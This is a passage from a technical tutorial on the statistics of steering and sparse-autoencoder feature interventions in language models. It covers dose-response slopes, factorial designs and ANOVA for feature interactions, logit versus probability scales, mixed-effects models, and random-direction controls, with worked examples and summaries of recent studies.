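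### The same dose on different prompts

If the slope for the France feature is 0.08 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, the feature interacts with the context, even if both lines are perfectly straight. For a proportional effect on prompt $c$,

$$y_c = (a + a_c)\,\Delta$$

where $a$ is the average slope and $a_c$ is the prompt's departure from it. Averaging the curves over prompts before looking at them hides $a_c$ completely. If half the prompts have a slope of 0.3 and the other half −0.1, the average curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.1, and the intervention backfires half the time. A report should therefore give the spread of the slopes and the share of prompts with the opposite sign.

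Steering vectors backfire on some prompts. Braun studied why in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations lay further apart along the vector. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so rewording the training prompts doesn't seem to fix the problem.

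Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The data are also consistent with the direction being accurate and later layers using it differently on different prompts. Activations at the steered layer aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Plotting a dose-response curve for each prompt would at least show whether the curves are straight lines with different slopes.

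In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this work to six models and 38 datasets. They fitted a straight line to the average logit difference between the desired and undesired answers as the steering multiplier changed, and defined steerability as the slope of that line. The squared length of the steering vector divided by the total spread within the two groups of activations predicted this slope well, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset, and also after they controlled for the layer.

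The steering vector's length may explain part of this correlation. A longer vector changes the activations more for the same multiplier, which raises the slope, and its squared length is also the numerator of the predictor. But length can't explain all of it, since the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences, which ignores the vector's length, predicted the slope almost as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is correlational. They also average over prompts before fitting the slope, so it measures how steerable a dataset is as a whole, not how much the effect varies between prompts.

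Steering with SAE features has similar problems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main experiments of Templeton and colleagues with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1-8B. Basic steering worked, but the results were sensitive to the layer, strength and context. The S-curve predicts some of the sensitivity to strength, because as strength increases, the generated text shows no visible effect, then the concept, then nonsense, even if the logits move steadily.

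A steady shift in the logits may also leave the text unchanged, because an unlikely token can become much more likely without becoming the most likely one. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added directions for contrasts such as English versus French to the activations of language models. The log-odds shifted systematically for many of the directions, but control over the generated text remained limited.

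### Do a feature's effects point in one direction?

Hoang and colleagues made the most thorough test so far of whether one SAE feature does the same thing in different contexts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, ablates a feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records the change in every logit in the vocabulary, relative to a reconstruction that keeps the feature. Each context contributes one long vector. The method scales these vectors to length 1, so that only their directions matter, and averages the cosine over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

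$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(y_i, y_k)$$

If $C$ is at least 0.80, the feature has one consistent direction. Otherwise the method tests for other patterns, including effects that lie along one line but with opposite signs, effects that cluster around a few directions, and effects that stay within a space of a few dimensions.

The experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B after layer 12 and three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The SAEs differ in how they keep most feature strengths at zero. The ReLU SAE uses a penalty during training, and the TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies that limit across a whole batch and also learns nested sets of features, from general to specific.

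Features came from five tasks. In four of them the answer depends on the prompt:

- Literal Sequence Copying: the prompt repeats a random string of words, and the model has to produce the word that followed it the first time.
- Word Content: the prompt assigns labels to sets of words, and the model has to find one of these sets in a jumble and give its label.
- PrOntoQA: the model has to apply rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
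- Token Translation: the model has to continue a list of translations, which also draws on vocabulary it already knows.

The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and across nearly all its prompt templates. They call these features pointer-like because each supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt. The fifth task, RAVEL, is about facts, such as which country Paris is in. For this task, they searched for a small set of features that, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, would change the answer to Japan without changing other facts about Paris. They call these features value-like.

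The pointer-like features clearly affected accuracy. Ablating 20 of them in the Matryoshka SAE cut accuracy on PrOntoQA from 100% to 17.9%, while ablating 20 similarly active features left it at 92.1% on average. The smallest drop was only to 95.7%, for five ReLU features in the copying task. But very few features of either kind had a consistent direction.

| SAE | Value-like features tested | With one direction | Within a few dimensions | Pointer-like features | With one direction |
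|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 135 | 0 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) | 50 | 1 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 54 | 2 |

The value-like counts exclude features with too little usable data, mostly those with a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts. A pointer-like feature shared by several tasks counts once for each task. Of the 239 pointer-like features, 159 fitted no pattern that the method could define, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, and three had effects in one direction.

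The pointer-like result makes sense because a feature that helps copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects can't all point in the same direction. The value-like result is more surprising, because a feature for France might seem to have similar effects in every context. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing it could make the names of other countries more likely in one sentence and shift predictions about language or grammar in another.

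These numbers are strong evidence against the view that an SAE feature changes the whole output in the same way in every context. Most features could still have a partly consistent effect, because the threshold is high. If each effect consists of a part common to all contexts and an unrelated part of equal size, $C$ is about 0.5, and the feature falls below the threshold even though half of the squared length of its effect is stable. The cosine also gives every token equal weight, so two effects can agree on all the plausible next tokens and still have a low cosine because they differ on thousands of tokens that the model would never produce.

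The analysis doesn't measure slopes, either. Scaling the vectors to length 1 removes the size of each effect, so even the features that passed could have a large effect on one prompt and a tiny one on another. Ablation also tests only one change per context, so it can't show whether the effect is proportional to the size of the change. Many of the features that failed could still have a steady slope for the logit difference between two particular tokens, but finding out requires choosing the tokens and measuring it. The results also come from one small model, one layer and features selected for particular tasks.

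### Predicting small effects from the local slope

KL divergence, unlike the cosine, gives more weight to likely tokens. A researcher can predict its value for a small change without making the change, by computing how the output responds to an infinitesimal push. For a change of $\Delta$ along the decoder direction $d_i$, the prediction is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^2\; d_i^\top G\, d_i$$

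$G$ is the Fisher information matrix at the current activation. It combines the sensitivity of the model's final vector to small changes in that activation with the spread of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The prediction treats the logits as linear in $\Delta$.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared this prediction with measured effects. For very small changes to the activations of 11 models, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Over 303 ablations of 57 SAE features in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the predicted and measured divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997. The rank correlation between how active the feature was and the measured divergence was 0.896.

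This result is useful for finding which of thousands of features matter on a prompt without ablating each one. It also suggests that ablation, which keeps a feature within its natural range, is often a small enough change for the local slope to be informative. But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would be 1 even if every measured divergence were the square root of the predicted one. A correctly predicted divergence also doesn't show which tokens become more likely.

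The result is also compatible with Gemma-2-2B having few consistent directions. $G$ depends on the activation, so it must be recomputed for every prompt. A feature's response can be nearly linear on each prompt but have a different slope each time, so an accurate local approximation on one prompt is no reason to expect the same effect on another.

The approximation gets worse for large clamps. In another experiment, Picozzi used $G$ to predict the ratio of unwanted change caused by a plain steering step to that caused by a step designed to keep such change small. At three increasing step sizes, the measured ratio was 92%, 86% and 76% of the prediction. These percentages don't carry over to SAE clamps, but the same kind of error should affect them.

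Suppose a feature is at its maximum strength of 6, and ablating it causes a divergence of 0.01. Clamping it to 60 changes it by 54 units, nine times as much as ablation does, so the formula predicts 81 times the divergence, or 0.81. For clamping to 600, it predicts 98. The predicted divergence keeps growing with the square of the change, but the real divergence has to level off as the output settles on a distribution that no longer depends on the prompt. The ablation result doesn't show where between 6 and 600 the formula stops working, so an experimenter who plans to clamp at 60 has to measure the effect there.

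## Changing two features: factorial designs and analysis of variance

Two features can each have a straight dose-response curve even if their effects don't add when both are changed. To find out whether the effects add, an experimenter has to change both features in the same run and compare the result with the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. The usual method is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the levels of two or more factors. The smallest factorial design has two factors with two levels each and takes four runs.

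### The 2×2 test

Suppose the text is again "Her flight landed in", and the readout is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Milan". Feature A represents France and feature B represents capital cities. The four runs, which statisticians call cells, give these logit differences:

| | B unchanged | B clamped |
|---|---|---|
| A unchanged | 0 | 2 |
| A clamped | 1 | 4 |

Clamping A alone raises the logit difference by 1, and clamping B alone raises it by 2. If the effects added, clamping both would raise it by 3, but it rises by 4. The interaction contrast measures the gap:

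$$I = y_{\text{both}} - y_A - y_B + y_{\text{neither}} = 4 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 1$$

A contrast of zero means the effects add at these doses. Here it is positive, so the two features reinforce each other. The contrast also equals the change in one feature's effect when the other is clamped. Clamping B raises A's effect from 1 to 2, and clamping A raises B's effect from 2 to 3.

A feature's main effect is its average effect over the levels of the other feature, which is 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B. In a 2×2 design, the two main effects always sum to the joint effect, here 4, because the A-only and B-only cells cancel, so their sum can't show whether the effects are additive. A test of additivity has to compare the joint effect with the sum of the effects of A alone and B alone, both measured from the cell in which neither feature changes.

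The four cells must also differ only in the features. The SAE's reconstruction error can look like an interaction if it is present in only some of the runs, but if it is present in all four, the shift it causes cancels out of the contrast.

Clamping one feature can change the natural strength of another at a later layer. Suppose B is at a later layer than A, and clamping A raises B's natural strength from 2 to 5. Clamping B to 10 then adds 8 units in the B-only run but only 5 in the joint run. B's effect will seem smaller in the joint run simply because B was increased by less. Steering B by a fixed amount keeps the increase the same in both runs.

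### Four prompts and an F test

One prompt gives only one contrast, so we can't tell from it how other prompts would behave. Here are made-up results for four prompts, with the same averages as before.

| Prompt | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
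| Mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |

The simplest analysis uses only the last column. The four contrasts have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the standard error of the mean is 0.41/√4, or 0.20. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives t = 4.9.

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) gives the same answer by splitting the variation into parts. A sum of squares is the total of the squared distances from an average. The 16 measurements have an average of 1.75 and a total sum of squares of 45, which divides as follows.

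| Source | Sum of squares | Variation of this effect between prompts | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 9 | 0.125 | 216 |
| Feature B | 25 | 0.125 | 600 |
| Interaction of A and B | 1 | 0.125 | 24 |
| Differences between the prompts' averages | 9.625 | | |

For the interaction, the sum of squares is the number of prompts times the squared mean contrast, divided by four. Its variation between prompts is the sum of the squared distances of the four contrasts from their mean, also divided by four. Each sum of squares has a number of degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently. The interaction has one. Its variation between prompts has three, because the mean fixes the fourth contrast once the other three are known. F is the ratio of the two after dividing each by its degrees of freedom:

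$$F(1,3) = \frac{1/1}{0.125/3} = 24$$

This F value is the square of the t value, as it always is for a single contrast. Variation between prompts alone would tend to produce an F near 1.

The p-value is the probability of an F at least this large if the true average interaction were zero. Here it is 0.016, but this figure assumes that the contrasts are normally distributed, and four prompts are far too few to check that. A test without this assumption flips the signs of the contrasts in every possible way and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Four contrasts have only 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Using more prompts would fix this. Searching through many pairs of features also requires correcting for the number of tests.

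F depends on which variation goes in the denominator. If the experimenter treated the 16 runs as unrelated measurements, the differences between the prompts' averages would count as error, and F would fall from 24 to 1.2, with a p-value of about 0.3. Computing a contrast within each prompt removes those differences, because each prompt is compared only with itself.

### More than two levels

A 2×2 test covers one dose of each feature. With five clamp values each, there are 25 cells, and the usual model is

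$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + g_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the contributions of the two clamp values, and $g_{ij}$ is the interaction in that cell. In a complete grid, $g_{ij}$ is the cell's value minus its row mean, minus its column mean, plus the overall mean. The interaction has (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom.

The model puts no constraint on how $a_i$ changes from one clamp value to the next, so it tests additivity separately from proportionality. But one F value covers 16 different ways to depart from additivity, so the test can miss a modest interaction of one particular shape. A regression with a single product term, $k \times s \times t$ for doses $s$ and $t$, tests for only one shape and can detect it with less data.

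A product interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects when both doses are reduced. If each feature's separate effect is proportional to its dose and the interaction is $kst$, halving both doses halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. An interaction contrast of 1 would fall to 0.25, or to 0.01 if both doses were cut to a tenth of their original size.

### Three designs that produce an "interaction"

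Researchers report interactions from experiments that cross two interventions, two properties of the input text, or two properties of the output words. The arithmetic is the same in all three, but only crossing two interventions directly tests whether the effects of two feature changes are additive.

An experimenter who crosses two interventions keeps the text and the readout fixed. Two edits at the same layer and token add exactly in the activation, so a non-zero interaction contrast must come from later computation or from measurement error. The contrast doesn't show which later layer is responsible, and it applies only to the doses and kinds of prompt tested.

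A factorial design can cross two properties of the input without any intervention. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They counted the sentences since the last switch of each kind, which gave nine combinations of two three-valued "timers". They averaged the middle-layer activations for each combination in ten models and fitted the additive model above, with vectors in place of numbers. The additive part accounted for most of the variation among the nine averages.

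This is evidence about how the models represent the two counts together. It doesn't show that edits to the two counts would have additive effects on the output, because the layers after the middle one still have to process the activations. Nor did an additive representation guarantee that an edit would have a specific effect on the output. In the same models, Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved the activation from one value of the language timer to the next and measured the log-odds of an English continuation against a German one. The effect of this move minus that of an equally large move along the topic timer averaged −0.005 and was positive in only five of the ten models.

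Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, crossed words with grammatical classes to test whether the activation for "walk" as a verb is the sum of a part for "walk" and a part for verbs, or also contains an interaction specific to the combination. In six pretrained models, this interaction made up 10 to 25% of the variation between the averages for nouns and verbs at the deepest layer, and less than 1% at the embedding layer. Such an interaction can't be assigned to any particular pair of features, because changing an input property changes many features at once, and layers before the measured one have already combined them.

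Crossing two properties of the output words requires only one intervention. Suppose an experimenter clamps one feature and sorts the changes in the logits by type of word. The average change is 0 for words that are neither formal nor emotional, 1 for words that are only formal, 2 for words that are only emotional, and 4 for words that are both. The contrast is again 1 (4 − 2 − 1 + 0), so clamping the feature raises the logits of words with both properties by more than the sum of the increases for each property alone.

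But a completely linear model could produce the same result. Every word has its own unembedding vector, so the changes along the direct path can form any pattern across words and still be exactly proportional to the dose and additive with other interventions. An interaction between word properties is useful for describing what one feature promotes, but it can't show whether the effects of two interventions add.

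Some designs mix these types. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, crossed steering strength with the type of word pair. They steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct along a direction that separates statements the model supports from those it opposes, and had it choose between the words in a pair. The slope of the logit difference against steering strength was 0.795 for pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", and 0.03 for neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". They report that the first slope is significant and the second is not, but these results don't directly test the interaction, which is the difference between the slopes. Their figures imply that this difference is more than 25 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so the conclusion holds here. With noisier data, one slope could easily reach significance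 and the other just miss it without any clear difference between them.

### An interaction on one scale can vanish on another

Suppose a token has log-odds of −2 when neither feature changes, −1 when either changes alone, and 0 when both do. The interaction contrast is 0 − (−1) − (−1) + (−2) = 0, so the effects add exactly in log-odds. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.50. In probability, each feature alone adds 0.15 and both together add 0.38, which is a positive interaction of 0.08.

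The sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. If the same interventions start from log-odds of 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the interaction is −0.08. An experimenter who measures probabilities would find that the features reinforce each other on prompts where the token is unlikely and interfere on prompts where it is likely, even though only the starting point on the softmax curve differs.

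Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a made-up memory experiment in which the share of correct answers falls faster over time in one condition than in the other. Psychologists want to know whether the quality of the stored memory also falls faster in that condition. The answer depends on the curve that relates quality to correct answers, and nobody knows its exact shape. Loftus tried four rising curves. With two of them, quality also fell faster in that condition, with another it fell at the same rate in both, and with the last it fell faster in the other condition.

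He also identified the interactions that are safe from this, called crossover interactions, in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. For example, A might raise the logit difference when B is off and lower it when B is on. No order-preserving rescaling can remove such a reversal. Without a crossover, some rescaling can make the effects add. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. They also surveyed psychologists, textbooks and published articles, and concluded that the field had remained largely unaware of the distinction.

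In a 2×2 design, the effect of A is its main effect minus half the interaction contrast when B is off, and plus half when B is on. In the flight example, these effects are 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The effect reverses, producing a crossover, only if half the contrast is larger in absolute value than the main effect. If half the contrast is smaller in absolute value than both main effects, the interaction is therefore always removable. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the warning to main effects, arguing that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 ANOVA is uninterpretable when the link between the measure and the underlying quantity is unknown.

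By this rule, the interaction in the flight example is removable. Adding 2 to each logit difference and taking the logarithm gives log 2, log 3, log 4 and log 6. Since 2 × 6 = 3 × 4, the effects add exactly on that scale.

The interaction is probably still meaningful, because psychologists' main difficulty is not knowing the exact curve that relates their measurements to the quantity of interest, and for language models we do know it. Loftus notes that a researcher who knows the curve can avoid the problem by converting the measurements and analysing the quantity of interest directly. Here the curve is softmax, so we can convert probabilities to logit differences exactly. The transformation log(y + 2), however, has no role in the model and works only because I chose the 2 to fit these four numbers.

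Logits are the right scale for studying how the network combines two changes, because contributions to the final vector add up in the logits, apart from normalisation. If the effects on a logit difference are additive, each intervention multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Questions about outcomes, such as how often two steering vectors together produce an unsafe reply, should be answered with probabilities, even if the logits are perfectly additive. Any report of an interaction should state which scale was used.

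Even on the logit scale, a removable interaction is ambiguous. The two features might interact in an MLP in the middle of the model, or their effects might add until close to the end, where a step such as the final normalisation compresses the total. A 2×2 table of logit differences can't distinguish these explanations unless the interaction crosses over.

More clamp levels can help test whether an interaction could be removed by rescaling the output. Suppose the features have three levels each, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $a$, $b$, $c$, and that their effects add on some unknown scale. If $r + b > q + c$ and $q + a > p + b$, then adding the inequalities and cancelling $b$ and $q$ gives $r + a > p + c$. This condition is called double cancellation. In an example from Loftus, the measured values satisfy both premises (0.70 > 0.65 and 0.45 > 0.35), but the value is 0.50 for $r$ and $a$ and 0.55 for $p$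 and $c$, so no order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction. A 2×2 design has too few cells for this test. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) develops a test for removable interactions when the link between concept and measure may be non-linear.

### Where the error comes from

A language model's forward pass is in principle deterministic, whereas a person in a psychology experiment may answer the same question differently on different days. If the experimenter counted a thousand runs of one prompt as a thousand observations, the standard error would be almost zero and even a tiny interaction would look certain.

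Rounding can matter for a contrast even though it isn't random sampling, because a contrast combines eight logits from four runs. In bfloat16, each logit near 20 may be off by up to 0.0625, and in the worst case the eight errors add up to 0.5. The combined error is typically closer to 0.1, so an interaction of about that size on one prompt could be an artefact of the number format.

The error term should include the variation that comes from the choice of prompts and words. An experimenter who reports that two features reinforce each other usually means that this holds beyond the four sentences tested, so the error term should reflect how much the contrast would change with a different sample. A prompt with logits for 10,000 words still counts as one prompt, because a single edited activation produced all of those logits.

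Herbert Clark made the corresponding point about words in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists at the time often tested whether an effect would generalise to new people, but not whether it would generalise to new words. A significant result might therefore depend on a few unusual words. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say the critique profoundly influenced the analysis of language and memory studies, although they think many researchers misunderstood it.

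The mistake can produce many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. They compared tests that average over words and treat people as the sample with tests that average over people and treat words as the sample. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. In language model experiments, prompts can take the place of people. An analysis that averages over a word list and tests across prompts generalises to new prompts but not to new words.

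Whether this matters depends on the claim and the design. For a claim about "Paris" and "Milan", those two words are the whole population of interest, but for a claim about formal words in general, the 20 words on the list are a sample. When the experimenter crosses two interventions, every word appears in all four cells, so differences between the words' ordinary logits cancel, leaving the variation in how strongly the interaction affects each word. When the experimenter crosses word properties, each word belongs to only one cell, so a few unusual words in the formal and emotional group can create an interaction by themselves, and adding prompts does not remove it.

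### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can handle prompts and words together. It contains fixed effects, which are the averages the experimenter wants to estimate, and random effects, which describe how individual prompts and words depart from those averages. For two features and prompt $p$, a basic version is

$$y = (\beta_0 + u_p) + \beta_A A + \beta_B B + (\beta_{AB} + w_p)\,AB + \varepsilon$$

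$A$ and $B$ are 1 if the feature is clamped and 0 if it isn't. The random intercept $u_p$ lets the baseline vary between prompts, and the random slope $w_p$ lets the interaction vary. A fuller model adds random slopes for $A$ and $B$ and similar terms for words. With 0/1 coding, $\beta_A$ is the effect of $A$ when $B$ is off, which is 1 in the flight example. If the levels are coded as −½ and ½ instead, $\beta_A$ is the main effect of $A$, which is 1.5. The interaction is 1 under either coding.

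Lu and colleagues used mixed-effects models in their steering study. In one test, they steered the same model at 11 strengths while it judged whether 175 news headlines were positive or negative. They fitted a straight line to the response, with a random intercept for each headline. The estimated slope was 0.734 (95% confidence interval 0.694 to 0.773).

The random intercepts allow for some headlines being more positive than others before steering. But without random slopes, the analysis assumes that steering has the same effect on every headline. If the effect varies, the confidence interval is too narrow. Suppose the true slopes vary between headlines with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 11 evenly spaced doses from −1 to 1, a model with only random intercepts would give a standard error about a third of the correct one. The effect that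 Lu and colleagues found is large enough that it would easily remain significant after such a correction, but a small interaction might not.

The choice of intervention strengths is a second reason for caution about using these results as evidence of linearity. Lu and colleagues first selected a range of strengths in which the average response changed steadily in one direction, then ran the experiments within it. This is sensible for showing that a direction controls a judgment, but it excludes the strengths at which the response levels off or reverses.

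In a balanced experiment with one contrast per prompt, the t test on the contrasts already allows the interaction to vary between prompts. It is a good first analysis because it is hard to misspecify. Mixed-effects models are worth the extra trouble when both prompts and words are samples, or when some cells are missing.

### Interactions need more data

An interaction is harder to estimate than a main effect. Suppose the four cell means are independent and each has standard error $\sigma$. Variances add whether the means are added or subtracted, so the interaction contrast has variance $4\sigma^2$ and standard error $2\sigma$. A main effect uses the same four means but divides the result by two, so its standard error is $\sigma$. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many prompts. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect,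 reaching the same t value takes sixteen times as many.

Cells are independent when each uses different prompts, as when an experimenter compares naturally occurring texts. Interventions allow a better design, in which each prompt goes through all four cells. In the four-prompt example, the standard error of the interaction is 0.20 with shared prompts, but it would have been 0.91 if the same sixteen values had come from unrelated prompts. Sharing prompts doesn't guarantee a precise estimate, though, because the interaction itself may vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

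### Checking an interaction share against a known answer

Researchers often summarise an interaction as its share of the total variation. This share is biased upwards because it is calculated from squared estimates, which noise makes larger on average. If the true interaction is $I$ and its estimate has standard error $s$, the squared estimate is on average $I^2 + s^2$. The estimated share will therefore be above zero even if the effects add perfectly.

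Across the ten models Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested, the interaction accounted for 10.1% of the variation between the nine averages. To see how much of this was noise, they built artificial data with exactly additive averages and the same variation between documents as the real data. The same analysis gave an interaction share of 5.2% for the artificial data, so roughly half of the original figure would be expected even if the averages were exactly additive. Pythia-1.4B had the highest share in the real data, 16.8%, but also the highest in the artificial data, 11.2%.

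When they shuffled the timer labels, which destroys any real pattern, the share rose to about 50%. Pure noise should produce about this share, because nine averages have eight degrees of freedom around their mean and four of those belong to the interaction. The share expected from noise is one-third for a 2×2 design and two-thirds for a 5×5 design, so comparing raw interaction shares between experiments with different numbers of levels is misleading.

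They also found that including the interaction made predictions of new data slightly worse. An additive fit to half of the documents explained 81.0% of the variation between the averages in the other half, while a fit with a separate value for each of the nine combinations explained 78.2%. Most of the additional variation that the second fit captured was specific to the documents used to fit it.

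Houghton and colleagues remove the bias by dividing the observations into two halves, estimating the interaction in each, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the halves are independent, so on average they cancel in the product. To check the method, they constructed 252,000 sets of artificial representations with known interaction shares. With 24 observations per cell and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate was 0.101 for a true share of 0.100 and 0.503 for a true share of 0.500. When there was no interaction, they detected one about 5% of the time, which is the intended false-positive rate.

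Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between words and classes. Networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, still had a detectable interaction in 45% of these cases. The earlier check makes a measurement fault a less likely explanation. Linear networks can't create an interaction from additive inputs, so the interaction probably comes from the ReLU.

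The same precautions are easy to take with feature interventions. An experimenter can replace each prompt's "both" value with the exact additive prediction, add realistic noise, and see how large an interaction the analysis finds. Adding a known amount, such as 0.5, to the same cell shows whether the analysis recovers it. The experimenter can also make both edits after the final normalisation. Only the unembedding remains at that point, so raw logits must respond additively, and an interaction larger than rounding error means there is a bug.

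### Why a p-value is not enough

The interaction in those ReLU networks was detectable far more often than expected by chance, but in the widest networks its median share was only 0.56%. An interaction can be statistically significant and still be small. If 1,000 prompts have an average contrast of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, t is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002. But a contrast of 0.01 changes the odds by only 1% compared with the additive prediction, which will rarely matter.

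A share of variation can also make a large interaction look small. In the flight example, the three effects have sums of squares of 9, 25 and 1, so the interaction is only 3% of the variation between conditions. Yet the joint effect in logits is a third larger than the additive prediction, and the two interventions together multiply the odds of "Paris" against "Milan" by 55, rather than the 20 expected if their effects added in logits. The interaction contrast in logits, reported with a confidence interval and the additive prediction, is much easier to interpret than a share of variation. For the four prompts, the contrast is 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 1.65, and the additive prediction for the joint effect is 3.

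A high p-value is not evidence of additivity either. If four prompts gave contrasts of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the mean would be 0.5 and the 95% interval would run from about −1.5 to 2.5. Those data are compatible with no interaction, or with one twice as large as the one in the flight example. To support a claim that two effects add, the experimenter should decide in advance how large an interaction would matter, say 0.1 logits, and use enough prompts that the whole interval falls between −0.1 and 0.1.

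## Controls that show an effect is specific to a feature

A dose-response curve or an interaction contrast shows how the logits respond to a change in the activation, but not whether the choice of feature mattered. Almost any large enough change to an activation will move some logits, so another change of the same size might have had the same effect.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, found that this problem is common. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They looked for SAE features whose suppression would make the models less likely to reveal these details. In each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail, they subtracted twice the chosen feature's contribution from the activation.

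Suppression worked in 17 of the 36 cases when judged only by the log-probability of the correct details. A stricter test also required the correct details to drop in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the feature's effect on both measures to be at least five times that of a random change of the same size. Only one case passed this test, and only three passed even when the threshold was lowered to two times.

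### Random directions of the same length

The simplest control replaces the feature's decoder direction with a random one and keeps the length of the change the same. If the experimenter edits several tokens, the control should edit the same tokens by the same amounts. If the random edit moves the logit difference as much as the feature edit does, this suggests that the size of the change explains the effect.

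Beating a random direction is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random direction therefore barely overlaps with any given direction that later layers use, and may have little effect on the output. A harder control uses the decoder directions of other features in the same SAE, scaled to the same length. Lee and colleagues ran both controls, and their results for patients' names show how much the choice of control matters.

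| Model and layer | Feature's effect divided by the average random effect | SAE directions that beat the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | About 1,995 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | Above 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 0.37 | 20 of 20 |

The feature in Llama's layer 8 had a larger effect than the random directions but a smaller effect than most of the other SAE directions. The effect would have looked specific to the feature if random directions, the easier control, had been the only comparison. The ratio of 1,995 is less impressive than it sounds because its denominator, the random effect, was near zero and close to the smallest change the researchers could measure. The difference between the two effects is easier to interpret.

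A random direction can also have a consistent effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered the model OLMo towards or away from a category of story event labelled SOCIAL. At one strength, a random direction lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with that random direction, steering towards the category raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were +17.1 and −24.4 points, which would wrongly suggest that steering away has the larger effect. The researchers used only one random direction and acknowledge that another might have behaved differently.

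Twenty random directions are a better control than one, but the smallest p-value they can give is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the p-value when the feature beats all 20, because under the null hypothesis it is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats a comparison with 20 random directions as descriptive.

That study also matched the dose more strictly. For each control direction, the researchers looked for a strength that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering vector did, measured by KL divergence, and they found one in 94.7% of attempts. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's measure of the intended behaviour, while the controls stayed near zero. This method rules out general disruption as the explanation more convincingly than matching lengths does, because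 two changes of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

### Another feature that is active on the prompt

For ablation, a natural control is to remove a different feature that is active at the same token. Each comparison feature in Liu and Deng's ablation tests was a neighbour of the chosen feature, from the same layer and active at the same token of the same prompt. The two decoder directions were within 5% of each other in length, and the neighbour's top-ranked tokens did not form a coherent group.

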